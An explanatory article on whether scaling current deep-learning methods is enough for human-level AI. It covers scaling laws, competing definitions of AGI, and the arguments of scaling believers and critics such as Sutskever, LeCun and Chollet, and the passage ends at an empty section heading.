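# Is scaling existing deep-learning methods enough for human-level AI? The debate and the "more compute" critique of machine learning research

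## What "scaling", "existing methods" and "human-level AI" mean

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains large neural networks on large amounts of data. Most of the best-known AI systems of the 2020s, including chatbots, use it. Developers have improved these systems largely by using bigger networks, more data, and more computing power for training. Some researchers think that today's methods, with more computing power and a steady supply of small improvements, will reach human-level AI. Others think that at least one new kind of idea is still missing.

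In a related dispute, critics say that many machine learning papers recombine known parts, run them with more computing power than earlier work had, and credit the gain to a new idea. The two questions are whether scaling is enough for human-level AI and whether "it is only more compute" is a sound criticism of research. People on all sides use the key terms in different senses, and distinguishing these senses removes some of the disagreement.

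### Networks, training and compute

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many simple steps, mostly multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called parameters, and they start out random. Training means running examples through the network, measuring how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusting every parameter slightly to reduce that error.

A language model is trained on text, split into tokens (words or fragments of words), to predict the next token. The loss measures its error as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. A loss of 2, using natural logarithms, is equivalent to guessing among about seven equally likely tokens, since e² is roughly 7.4. This number is called the perplexity, so the loss is the log-perplexity.

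Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It is approximately six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the factor of six by counting the operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass through the network takes two, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, takes about four. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 5.9 × 10²³ operations.

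In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts unseen text at the end of this stage. All later training is called post-training. It includes reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to produce outputs that earn a reward, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems.

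Running the finished model also takes compute, called inference compute. This requires only the forward pass, at about two operations per parameter per token, so the 70-billion-parameter model uses about 140 billion operations for every token it writes. If it writes ten thousand tokens of reasoning before a hundred-token answer, it uses about a hundred times as much compute as it would for the answer alone. "More compute" can mean training compute or inference compute, and the arguments for the two differ.

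### The scaling law

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its compute, parameters or data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic form:

$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-a}$$

Here C is compute, A is a constant, and L∞ is a floor below which the loss does not fall regardless of compute. The floor exists because text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would make some errors. The exponent a determines how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. With a = 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss above the floor by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss above the floor would take 2²⁰ times the compute, roughly a millionfold increase. No one has proved that the curve continues, and *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the law as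 a local empirical model because different experimental ranges can have different slopes.

The figure of 0.05 comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who trained language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They fitted their curve without a floor, so the 11% comes off the whole loss, though they noted that the curve must flatten somewhere before zero. They also worked out that as the compute budget C grows, parameters should grow as C^0.73 and training tokens as C^0.27, so most of any new compute should go into a larger network.

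Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different division. They trained over 400 models and fitted a law with separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the lowest loss the formula allows. The middle term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the last term is the loss added by limited training data. With compute fixed at 6ND, a larger network must train on less data. The split that minimizes the loss has N growing as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). The fitted values of α and β are nearly equal, so N and D both grow roughly as the square root of compute, and the ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with scale, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes.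 For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommend about 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommend about 3.2 times as many of each.

They tested this by training a large model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as an earlier system, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test. The law is also named after Chinchilla.

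*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to two choices in the earlier work, which used small models and left the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers) out of its parameter count. Simulated training runs that followed the Chinchilla law, but with these two choices imposed, gave an exponent close to the earlier 0.73.

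The Chinchilla fit needed a correction too. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) rebuilt 240 of the data points from the colours of a published plot and found that one of the three original estimates did not match them. The fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed. The corrected law has a loss floor of 1.82 and exponents of 0.35 and 0.37. It gives a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which is the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

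These corrected numbers also show that an exponent means little without its floor. With the best split at every budget, the two-term law reduces to the simple one with a compute exponent of about 0.18. Ten times the compute then removes about 34% of the loss above the floor. That looks far better than 11%, but it amounts to less than 3% of Chinchilla's total loss, which the formula puts at about 1.97, with only 0.16 above the floor. The formula predicts only loss, so it cannot show whether removing the last few hundredths would add a great deal of ability or very little.

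### A fixed recipe or an evolving one

Chinchilla could be counted as an example of scaling or of a better method. Hoffmann and colleagues kept Gopher's architecture and compute but changed the balance between parameters and data. They also replaced the optimizer (the rule that turns measured errors into parameter changes) with a variant that gave a lower loss, and modified how text was split into tokens. Chinchilla was not a new kind of system, but simply enlarging Gopher in 2021 would not have produced it.

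"Existing methods" can thus mean a fixed recipe or an evolving one, which leads to three views. The strict scaling view is that today's recipe is enough for human-level AI if it is scaled up and otherwise unchanged. The incremental view is that scaling is enough if the usual small improvements, such as Chinchilla's new split, continue. The new-ideas view is that human-level AI needs at least one method of a different kind.

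The strict view is the easiest to test because it rules out so much. The incremental view can become impossible to disprove, because any new idea that works and is widely adopted then counts as an existing method. To be testable, it needs a cutoff date for "existing" methods and a limit on how large an improvement can be and still count as small.

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) sorts advances into three sizes: business-as-usual research and engineering, "standard breakthroughs" the size of OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, and paradigm shifts the size of the pretrained transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Business as usual clearly belongs to the incremental view and a paradigm shift to the new-ideas view. Standard breakthroughs cause misunderstandings because people classify them differently. Khoja and Hiscott expect that one standard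 breakthrough, in the ability to keep learning after training, plus ordinary engineering will be enough. Readers who see reasoning models as the old method with more reinforcement learning will count this forecast as support for the incremental view, while those who see them as a new kind of method will count it as support for new ideas.

### Three meanings of human-level AI

Human-level AI is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), and forecasts of it differ partly because forecasters mean different things by the term. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean comparison of such forecasts, includes two examples. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* predicted in October 2026 that AGI would come in 2027, but did not define it. LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters, gave a median date of 2050 in April and May 2026, using a definition of AI that beats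 the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the human cost.

LEAP's definition is a demanding version of the economic one, which counts AI as human-level once it outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI also uses a definition of this kind. Economic definitions depend only on what a system gets done and at what price, not on how it acquired its skill.

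Others define human level by breadth. Introducing a safety paper by its DeepMind laboratory, Google (2025) described AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure AI against it, they took ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human cognition, gave each a weight of 10%, and adapted the tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. The equal weights are a choice, so 57% need not mean that just over half the work is done. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026),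 the definition requires AI to match that adult in every ability, so strength in one cannot make up for a weakness in another.

The third definition concerns learning. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that skill at a task is only a product of intelligence, and that developers can give a system as much skill as they like with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skills. ARC Prize, which builds tests based on this idea, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

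The choice of definition favors one side of the debate before any evidence is considered. The economic definition is the most favorable to scaling, since it counts skill gained from more training data as much as any other skill. Under the breadth definition, much depends on the memory gap. Khoja and Hiscott point out that the models they scored stay frozen after training, and a longer training run doesn't change that. Chollet's definition seems the least favorable, because it discounts skill gained from more data. But Kaplan and colleagues found that larger networks reach a given loss with fewer training examples than smaller ones, so size alone can improve sample efficiency somewhat.

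GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, meets the efficiency standard on one benchmark but has not been shown to meet the economic standard. ARC Prize reported that on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. But AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists a score of 41.4% for it on AutomationBench, and Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, found no public evidence that it surpasses people at most economically valuable work. Part of the problem is its reliability on long tasks. According to 虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, the model can work alone for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, which few employers would accept, but for only about 70 minutes at an 80% success rate.

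A strict follower of Chollet could contest even the pass, because counting actions inside a game leaves out the enormous body of text the model was trained on. The AGI researcher Joscha Bach made a similar complaint to Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, saying that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet first. In the same article, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google takes nearly the opposite position. He treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Because the first large language models were general, though barely articulate, he thinks AGI arrived years ago.

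### How the two questions connect

The charge that a result is "only more compute" can mean two things. One is that the researchers gave their own method more compute than the baseline, the existing method they compare it with, and then wrongly credited the gain to their idea. That is a mistake whether or not scaling is enough for human-level AI. The other is that work without a new idea isn't worth much, even when it is honestly reported. Whether that is true depends on whether scaling is enough. If the incremental view is right, the field will reach human-level AI by enlarging and recombining known parts, so a paper that does this well is useful progress. If the new-ideas view is right, the same paper does not supply the idea that is missing.

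The same evidence also bears on both questions. If most past progress came from compute, the critics of the research literature would be right, and believers in scaling would have their best argument. If most of it came from better methods, both the critics' case and the strict scaling view would be weaker, and the incremental and new-ideas camps would still disagree about how new those methods were.

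## The case that scaling with incremental improvement is enough

The argument that known methods could reach human-level AI predates the chatbots that made it popular. In 2016 the safety researcher Paul Christiano used the word "prosaic" for human-level AI built without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He thought this was plausible and sketched how it might happen. A large neural network might reproduce the fast judgments people make without deliberating. Engineers could add simple mechanisms for memory and attention, then train the whole system with some variant of reinforcement learning. Christiano wanted safety researchers to prepare for this case, so he only had to show that it was plausible.

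In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argued from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In his account, researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision first built expert knowledge into their programs, which helped for a while and then stopped helping. As compute became cheaper, programs based on search or learning overtook the hand-built ones. Sutton thinks search and learning can use more or less unlimited compute.

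Sutton's essay argues that methods that make good use of extra compute will beat methods that don't. Readers often take more from it than that, but even if Sutton is right, today's networks could still be too poor at using compute to reach human level. Computers mastered Go only after researchers found a new method that combined search with learning from self-play. Sutton also doubts that language models are the right thing to scale.

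GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, led to a more specific claim. It had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and much the same design, yet it could do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (Gwern, 2020) distinguished a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one. In the strong version, once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behavior will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data. In the weak version, which Gwern attributed to DeepMind at the time, each part of an intelligent system scales, but researchers still have to invent the parts one by one.

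In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist restated the case in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that most of the techniques used to develop separate AI abilities draw on the intelligence produced by one much simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. If he is right, reinforcement learning applied to a weak predictor would achieve little, and much of the other progress in AI would depend on how quickly prediction improves.

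The argument has four premises: loss falls predictably with compute, lower loss brings general ability, lowering loss further will produce the abilities models still lack, and developers can get enough compute and data to lower it that far.

### Loss falls predictably with compute

The evidence for this is good over the range that laboratories have covered. Gwern had expected the curve to start bending by about 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3 went well past that size with no visible change. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) is a dialogue between an invented Believer and Skeptic. The Believer argues that a trend that has held while compute grew by a factor of 100 million should hold through another increase of the same factor.

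That is a long way to extend a fitted curve, and the GPT-4 forecast covered only scaling up a fixed recipe. In late 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of scaling, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Press leaks described the same trend at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The scaling law may still have held, because it predicts shrinking returns. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, ten times Chinchilla's compute would reduce its loss by less than 3%, so a laboratory could pay for that compute, get the predicted improvement, and still be disappointed.

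The usual reply is that pretraining is only one way to use compute. *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, a commentary from the think tank CFG, points to post-training and to reasoning models, which give better answers when they use more inference compute. It compares AI progress to the car industry when combustion engines were improving more slowly and the first hybrids and electric cars were reaching the market. Since an electric car isn't a bigger combustion engine, the comparison is awkward for the strict scaling view, but it fits the incremental view if reasoning models count as a small step.

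### Lower loss brings general ability

The loss averages over a huge number of guesses, and believers in scaling think the variety of those guesses makes the models general. Wei (2024), in *Intuitions on language models*, a talk he gave while at OpenAI, called next-word prediction on large data "massively multi-task learning". Depending on the sentence, predicting the next word can require grammar, arithmetic, or some idea of what students do at weekends.

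Pachocki describes the same process as compression, and Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains why the two are equivalent. A token the model gives probability *p* can be stored in −log₂ *p* bits and decoded by anyone with the same model. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes three. The average over a text is the model's loss, measured in bits instead of natural-log units (nats), so a lower loss means a smaller file. Patel's Believer says the most efficient way to compress a physics textbook is to understand the physics well enough to see where each argument is going.

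Gwern traced the process in bits per character. A model that knows nothing needs 8 bits. Learning how often each letter and space occurs brings this down to about 5, learning words brings it to 3 or 4, and learning which words go together brings it just under 3. At around 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense, and somewhere between 1 and 2 they sound human for a few sentences at a time. The remaining errors are rare but hard to remove. In a sentence about Janelle and her ice cream, knowing that the next pronoun is "she" saves one bit over a blind guess between "he" and "she". Averaged over the sentence's roughly 70 characters, the saving is less than 0.02 bits per character. Mistakes about whether someone in a story is still alive, or what a freezer does to ice cream, add even less to the average. Gwern concluded that the last bits are the most valuable, because a model can save them only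 by reasoning and by knowing about the world.

Experimental evidence supports the link between pretraining loss and task performance. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared transformer models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of text from the same corpus. Models with the same pretraining loss did equally well on a variety of tasks. On some tasks, models performed no better than chance until their loss fell below a threshold, and then improved.

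A newer analysis, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, qualifies this. It studied 19 reasoning models with downloadable parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Pretraining loss and release date together explained 90% of the variation in the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. But at a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved. Better post-training is the most likely reason. This fits Pachocki's picture of later techniques drawing on a predictor, but it also means that the loss does not capture a large part of what makes a model capable. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) makes the same objection to Pachocki's proposal that laboratories use the loss as a shared measure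 of progress, and adds that differences in tokenizers and training data make losses hard to compare between laboratories.

The human benchmark in Gwern's argument is also a problem. Gwern put human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and asked how a model that predicted text as well as a person could fail to understand it. But *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* finds that models already predict text better than people do, and casts doubt on the published figures for human performance. If models surpassed people at this task while still making elementary mistakes elsewhere, matching human loss does not give a model human-level ability.

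A defender of scaling can answer that average loss doesn't show where the errors are. A model can beat people on names, dates and boilerplate and still do worse on the few tokens that require thought. Predicting text can also be harder than writing it. Someone who writes down a large number followed by its two prime factors may have started with the factors and multiplied them, while a model that predicts the factors from the product must factorize it. I find no flaw in this answer, but it means that human-level AI requires a loss below the human one, and nobody knows how far below.

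Patel's Skeptic questions the step from compression to intelligence. The Skeptic argues that Einstein was intelligent because he could find relativity, and that knowing relativity does not make someone more intelligent. On this view, the training process does the compressing, and the network is only the result. The best answer is that GPT-3 can learn a task from examples in its prompt. Because its parameters do not change as it does this, the finished network must be doing the learning.

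Another weakness is that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which loss. Gwern admitted this in 2020, and the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same complaint when OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026, according to Don't Worry About the Vase. The past relationship between loss and ability is also easy to misread. Gwern compared a figure in bits with one in nats and concluded that the loss had roughly halved between GPT-2 and GPT-3. In a common unit, it fell by about a quarter, and the two models were tested on different texts. The premise gives believers good reason to expect more ability from a lower loss, but no way to calculate the loss at which human-level AI would arrive.

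### The missing abilities lie on the same curve

Believers argue mainly from past failures that later systems overcame. In December 2023 Patel's Skeptic pointed to SWE-bench, a test on real software problems, where GPT-4 scored 1.7% and Claude 2 scored 4.8%. The Skeptic took this as a sign that models trained on next-token prediction are terrible at putting complex information together over a long task. By late 2026 AI systems had found, confirmed and drafted patches for nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel that let users gain unauthorized privileges. They had also moved a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists both among the achievements of current AI. The weaknesses of 2023 were evidently not a fixed limit. But developers had by then added a great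 deal of reinforcement learning and inference compute, so this progress is better evidence for the incremental view than for the strict one.

Another argument comes from biology. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has shown that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its mass. Patel's Believer infers that a small increase in scale can make a large difference in ability. The same research shows that larger rodent species gain fewer neurons for their extra brain mass than larger primates do. Enlargement therefore helped animals whose brains already had a suitable design, and the analogy does not show whether the transformer is such a design.

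The most serious objection is that some of the models' gaps look like missing components. A model with frozen parameters does not acquire lasting knowledge from its work, however low its loss. Patel's Skeptic contrasts models with a child who hears that the sun is at the center of the solar system and at once sees the night sky differently. A network has to be trained on the same idea many times in many contexts, because each training example changes its parameters only slightly. The Believer replies that chimpanzees have worse intellectual handicaps, and that a brain three times the size, with some fine-tuning, was enough to overcome them. This reply is weak because it does not address the specific problem. A better reply is that models can already learn within a prompt, so longer contexts and external memory may supply much of what is missing without a new kind of network.

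Genewein and colleagues raise a more abstract worry, that scaling may work for some classes of problem and fail for others. For NP-hard problems, the work needed by known exact methods grows so fast with problem size that extra compute barely helps. But people handle such problems with good heuristics. Human-level AI would need heuristics as good as theirs, which is a much weaker requirement than solving the problems exactly.

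### Developers can get enough compute and data

According to Genewein and colleagues, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown by about four times a year, because the compute a dollar buys has grown by about 1.5 times a year and investment in hardware by about 2.5 times a year over the last decade. Better algorithms have also cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Together, these gains amount to roughly elevenfold annual growth in "effective compute", which they round down to ten. If that lasted until the end of the decade, effective compute would be about a thousand times today's. They consider it equally possible that the current paradigm reaches its limits by then.

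Spending is the easiest of these inputs to extrapolate too far. Patel's Believer put the cost of GPT-4 at 0.03% of Microsoft's annual revenue and calculated that spending could grow another 10,000-fold before reaching 1% of world economic output. At 2.5 times a year, that would take about ten years, after which spending could not outpace the economy for long. Hardware and algorithms would still improve, and at their recent rates they would raise effective compute about 4.5 times a year, less than half the present pace. The incremental view is compatible with a slowdown of that size, but it would delay the dates in any forecast based on the current trend.

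Power and chips may run short sooner. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, would be feasible by 2030. Electricity and chip production were the tightest constraints. A Chinese summary of the DeepMind report, Wallstreetcn's *谷歌DeepMind重磅报告*, says investment, chip supply and energy may not keep up with demand, and mentions data centers in space as one proposed workaround. Laboratories are also trying to get more from each chip. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, Friar (2026) describes OpenAI's plan to develop its hardware, models and products as one system, and reports the first measured results from its own chip, Jalapeño.

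The dispute about data depends on how much compute human-level AI needs. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, N equals D/20, and the usual formula for training compute becomes

$$C = 6ND = 0.3\,D^2$$

A hundred times the compute therefore requires ten times the data. Patel's Skeptic assumes that training an AI to write a scientific paper would take 10³⁵ operations. That would require about 6 × 10¹⁷ tokens, which the Skeptic estimates is 100,000 times the available supply of good text. Epoch AI's 2030 training run would need only about 800 trillion tokens. The group estimated the stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens in 2024, so the shortfall is less than threefold. Repeated passes over the same text, together with images and video, might cover a shortfall of that size, though they could not cover the 100,000-fold shortfall the Skeptic describes.

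Genewein and colleagues still expect high-quality text to run out later this decade. They think simulations, interactive environments and model-written text could replace it, although training today's models on their own output can make them worse. Patel's Believer explains how reinforcement learning might overcome the shortage. Suppose a model solves 1% of a set of difficult problems. Rewarding the successful attempts makes similar attempts more likely, the success rate rises to 10% and then 90%, and the developers move on to harder problems. The Skeptic replied in 2023 that nobody had shown reinforcement learning adding to a model's underlying abilities. Since then, according to Genewein and colleagues, post-training on artificial tasks and carefully selected data has begun to match or overtake pretraining as the largest use of training compute. Reinforcement learning needs a reliable way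 to tell good attempts from bad ones, which is easier to find for a proof or a program than for a business plan.

### Who holds the strict view and who the incremental one

Few prominent researchers hold the strict view in 2026. Gwern's strong hypothesis comes closest, but even Gwern called GPT-3's architecture obsolete and expected better ones. In 2020 Gwern named Sutskever and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, as the leading believers in the hypothesis. By late 2024 Sutskever was calling the 2010s the age of scaling and saying the field had returned to an age of "wonder and discovery".

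The incremental view has more support. Christiano's sketch fits it because it allows for added memory and new variants of reinforcement learning, as does Pachocki's argument, which allows for many techniques on top of the predictor. Patel's own estimate in 2023 was a 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would together produce AGI by 2040. He gave the other 30% to the possibility that language models and anything roughly like them will fall short.

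Google DeepMind backs scaling without thinking it sufficient. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) and the longer report both describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: scaling, paradigm shifts, coordination among many AI agents, and AI that improves AI. In the report, Genewein and colleagues' main doubt about the scaling route is whether growth can continue for long enough, since millions of fast copies of a human-level system would already be a great step up. They are less confident that scaling can reach human-level AI in the first place, and describe a "relatively broad consensus" that today's methods, including post-training and long reasoning, are insufficient for it.

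They do not conclude that the field needs a paradigm shift. The missing ingredients they list include nearly unlimited context, learning that continues after training (continual learning), and sound decisions in interactive settings. They call work on these "evolutions" of the current paradigm because large communities are already pursuing them with frontier models. They reserve "paradigm shift" for changes such as a completely new architecture or training procedure. By that classification, the report supports the incremental view. Khoja and Hiscott class continual learning as a standard breakthrough.

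## The case that new ideas are needed

In early 2025 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the news agency AFP that enlarging language models would not be enough to produce human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). François Chollet, Gary Marcus, Rich Sutton and Ilya Sutskever have made similar arguments. But they disagree about what is missing, so a method that satisfied one of them might not satisfy the others.

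### Five accounts of what is missing

LeCun thinks language models lack the understanding of the physical world that animals get from watching it and acting in it. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes a talk in which he called for systems that learn world models from sensory input, pick up intuitive physics from video, have consistent memory, and can plan. A world model predicts what will happen next, including the results of the agent's own actions. LeCun left Meta in 2025, and his startup AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to build such models, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

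Chollet's case starts from his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. He has described a language model as a large store of patterns and small programs, which it can retrieve and combine when a task resembles its training data. A task unlike that data needs a new program, worked out from a handful of examples. He proposes having a neural network suggest promising programs and an exact search test them. If a puzzle comes with three worked examples, the search discards any program that doesn't reproduce all three answers. In 2025 he co-founded a laboratory, Ndea, to pursue this approach.

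Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalize reliably only near their training data. He attributes this to their lack of operations on variables. A programmer can write the rule "the output equals the input" in one line that works for any input, but a network has to learn it from examples. He favors neurosymbolic systems, which combine networks with explicit rules and symbols.

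Sutton makes nearly the opposite objection. In an interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025, he argued that a language model learns what a person would say, while an intelligent agent learns what will happen and how to reach its goals. Pretraining gives the model no feedback on whether a statement was true or an action worked. Sutton wants agents that learn continually from the results of their own actions. He expects them to overtake language models, which he sees as another instance of the bitter lesson because training on human text is also a way of building in human knowledge. His former student David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, raised over $1 billion in April 2026 for a company that will train agents without human data.

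Sutskever is the closest of the five to the scaling camp. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he dated the age of scaling to roughly 2020 to 2025. He doubts that a further hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He mainly objects that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and he thinks human learning depends on some machine learning principle that the field has yet to use. He declined to describe his ideas about this principle, so outsiders can't assess them. He still trusts neural networks, and he expects a system that learns as well as a person within 5 to 20 years. He later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder (2025).

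These positions do not support any single replacement for today's approach. Marcus wants the built-in structure that Sutton considers a dead end. LeCun wants systems to learn mostly by observation, while Sutton considers trial and error central. Sutskever could be right about training even if the transformer remains in use. He also told Patel that it is somewhat ambiguous whether a more productive way of using compute counts as scaling. Several of the five run companies that will do best if today's approach falls short, just as the leaders of the big laboratories have a stake in its success.

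### Learning from few examples

A child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13, according to an estimate from BabyLM, a contest to train language models on similar amounts of text. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 150,000 times as many. Sutskever says that a 15-year-old knows far less than a model but knows it more deeply, and doesn't make some of the mistakes that models make. He compares a model to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. He thinks a student who practices for 100 hours and does nearly as well will probably have the better career.

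Part of the explanation lies in how models learn. In pretraining, each example changes the parameters only slightly. Reinforcement learning can extract even less from each attempt. As Sutskever describes the simplest version, a model may take thousands of steps before anyone grades its answer, and that one grade then has to train every step. If the model succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail grade carries on average

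$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. That is 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time and about 0.08 bits when it succeeds 1% of the time. Ten thousand tokens of ordinary text, at a loss of 2, carry about 29,000 bits. Most of those concern wording that is useless for any particular task, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but they help explain why reinforcement learning uses so much compute.

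One remedy is a value function, which estimates how well a task is going before it is over. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows something went wrong before the game ends. Sutskever expects value functions to make reinforcement learning more efficient, but he says anything they make possible could also be done without them, only more slowly. They are therefore not the principle he thinks is missing.

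Defenders of scaling reply that the comparison with children leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years. Pretraining has to supply some of what evolution gave the brain, so they think it is fairer to compare an adult with a pretrained model when both meet a new task. Sutskever accepts this argument for vision and movement, recalling that at five he could already recognize cars well enough to drive. But he does not accept it for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, and he infers that people have a better way of learning. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, is more cautious. He told Transformer that people may be better only at learning things that matter in the human world, which would not include how a protein folds.

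The claim that children need less data than language models depends on how visual input is counted. In 2024 LeCun estimated that a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the optic nerve, roughly fifty times the text used to train a large language model of the time. He meant to show how little information text contains, but if those bytes count as training data, the child has had more than the model. They probably shouldn't count in full, because successive images are highly redundant and people born blind learn to talk and reason without them.

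GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games show that by late 2026 the gap had narrowed for tasks given to a model after training. These results count against the claim that language models can only retrieve what they have stored, but they don't affect the comparison with a child's 100 million words.

### Learning after deployment

A new employee gets better at the job by doing it, while a language model starts each conversation with the parameters it had when training ended. Sutskever thinks the term AGI has obscured the importance of this kind of continual learning. A person knows very little compared with a model and relies on it instead. Sutskever pictures superintelligence as a brilliant 15-year-old who can learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

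Simply leaving the training process running does not work well, because new learning damages old learning. All of a network's knowledge shares the same parameters. Suppose one small training step lowers the loss on new data. To a first approximation, the loss on the old data changes by

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

Here η is the step size, and each g is a gradient, the list of numbers that describes how the loss changes with each parameter. When the two gradients conflict, their dot product is negative and the old loss goes up. Researchers call the result catastrophic forgetting. Ordinary training avoids it by shuffling the data so that every kind of example keeps recurring, but a deployed system receives data in whatever order events happen.

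Networks can also lose the ability to learn. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which involved telling two kinds of image apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers would achieve. The networks kept learning when the researchers reset a small fraction of their least-used units after each example. These were small networks trained from scratch, so the numbers may not carry over to large pretrained models. The fix was also a modest change to the standard algorithm, which is consistent with the incremental view.

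Developers work around the problem with long prompts, written notes and periodic retraining, but each method has limits. At about 1.3 tokens per word, someone who reads, hears and writes 30,000 words a day would fill a million-token prompt in less than four weeks. Notes can hold facts for longer, but a written description of a skill such as swimming is a poor substitute for having it. Retraining moves lessons into the model's parameters, but it takes time, and the developer must decide which lessons to keep.

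Everyone in this debate accepts that the gap exists, and Transformer still reported it in mid-2026. They disagree about how large a change is needed to close it. Google DeepMind's researchers treat the change as an evolution of current methods, while Sutton sees the gap as a reason to start from different ones. Closing it would give AI systems an advantage that people lack because, as Patel points out, copies of one model could learn different jobs at the same time and then pool what they had learned.

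### Acting in the physical world

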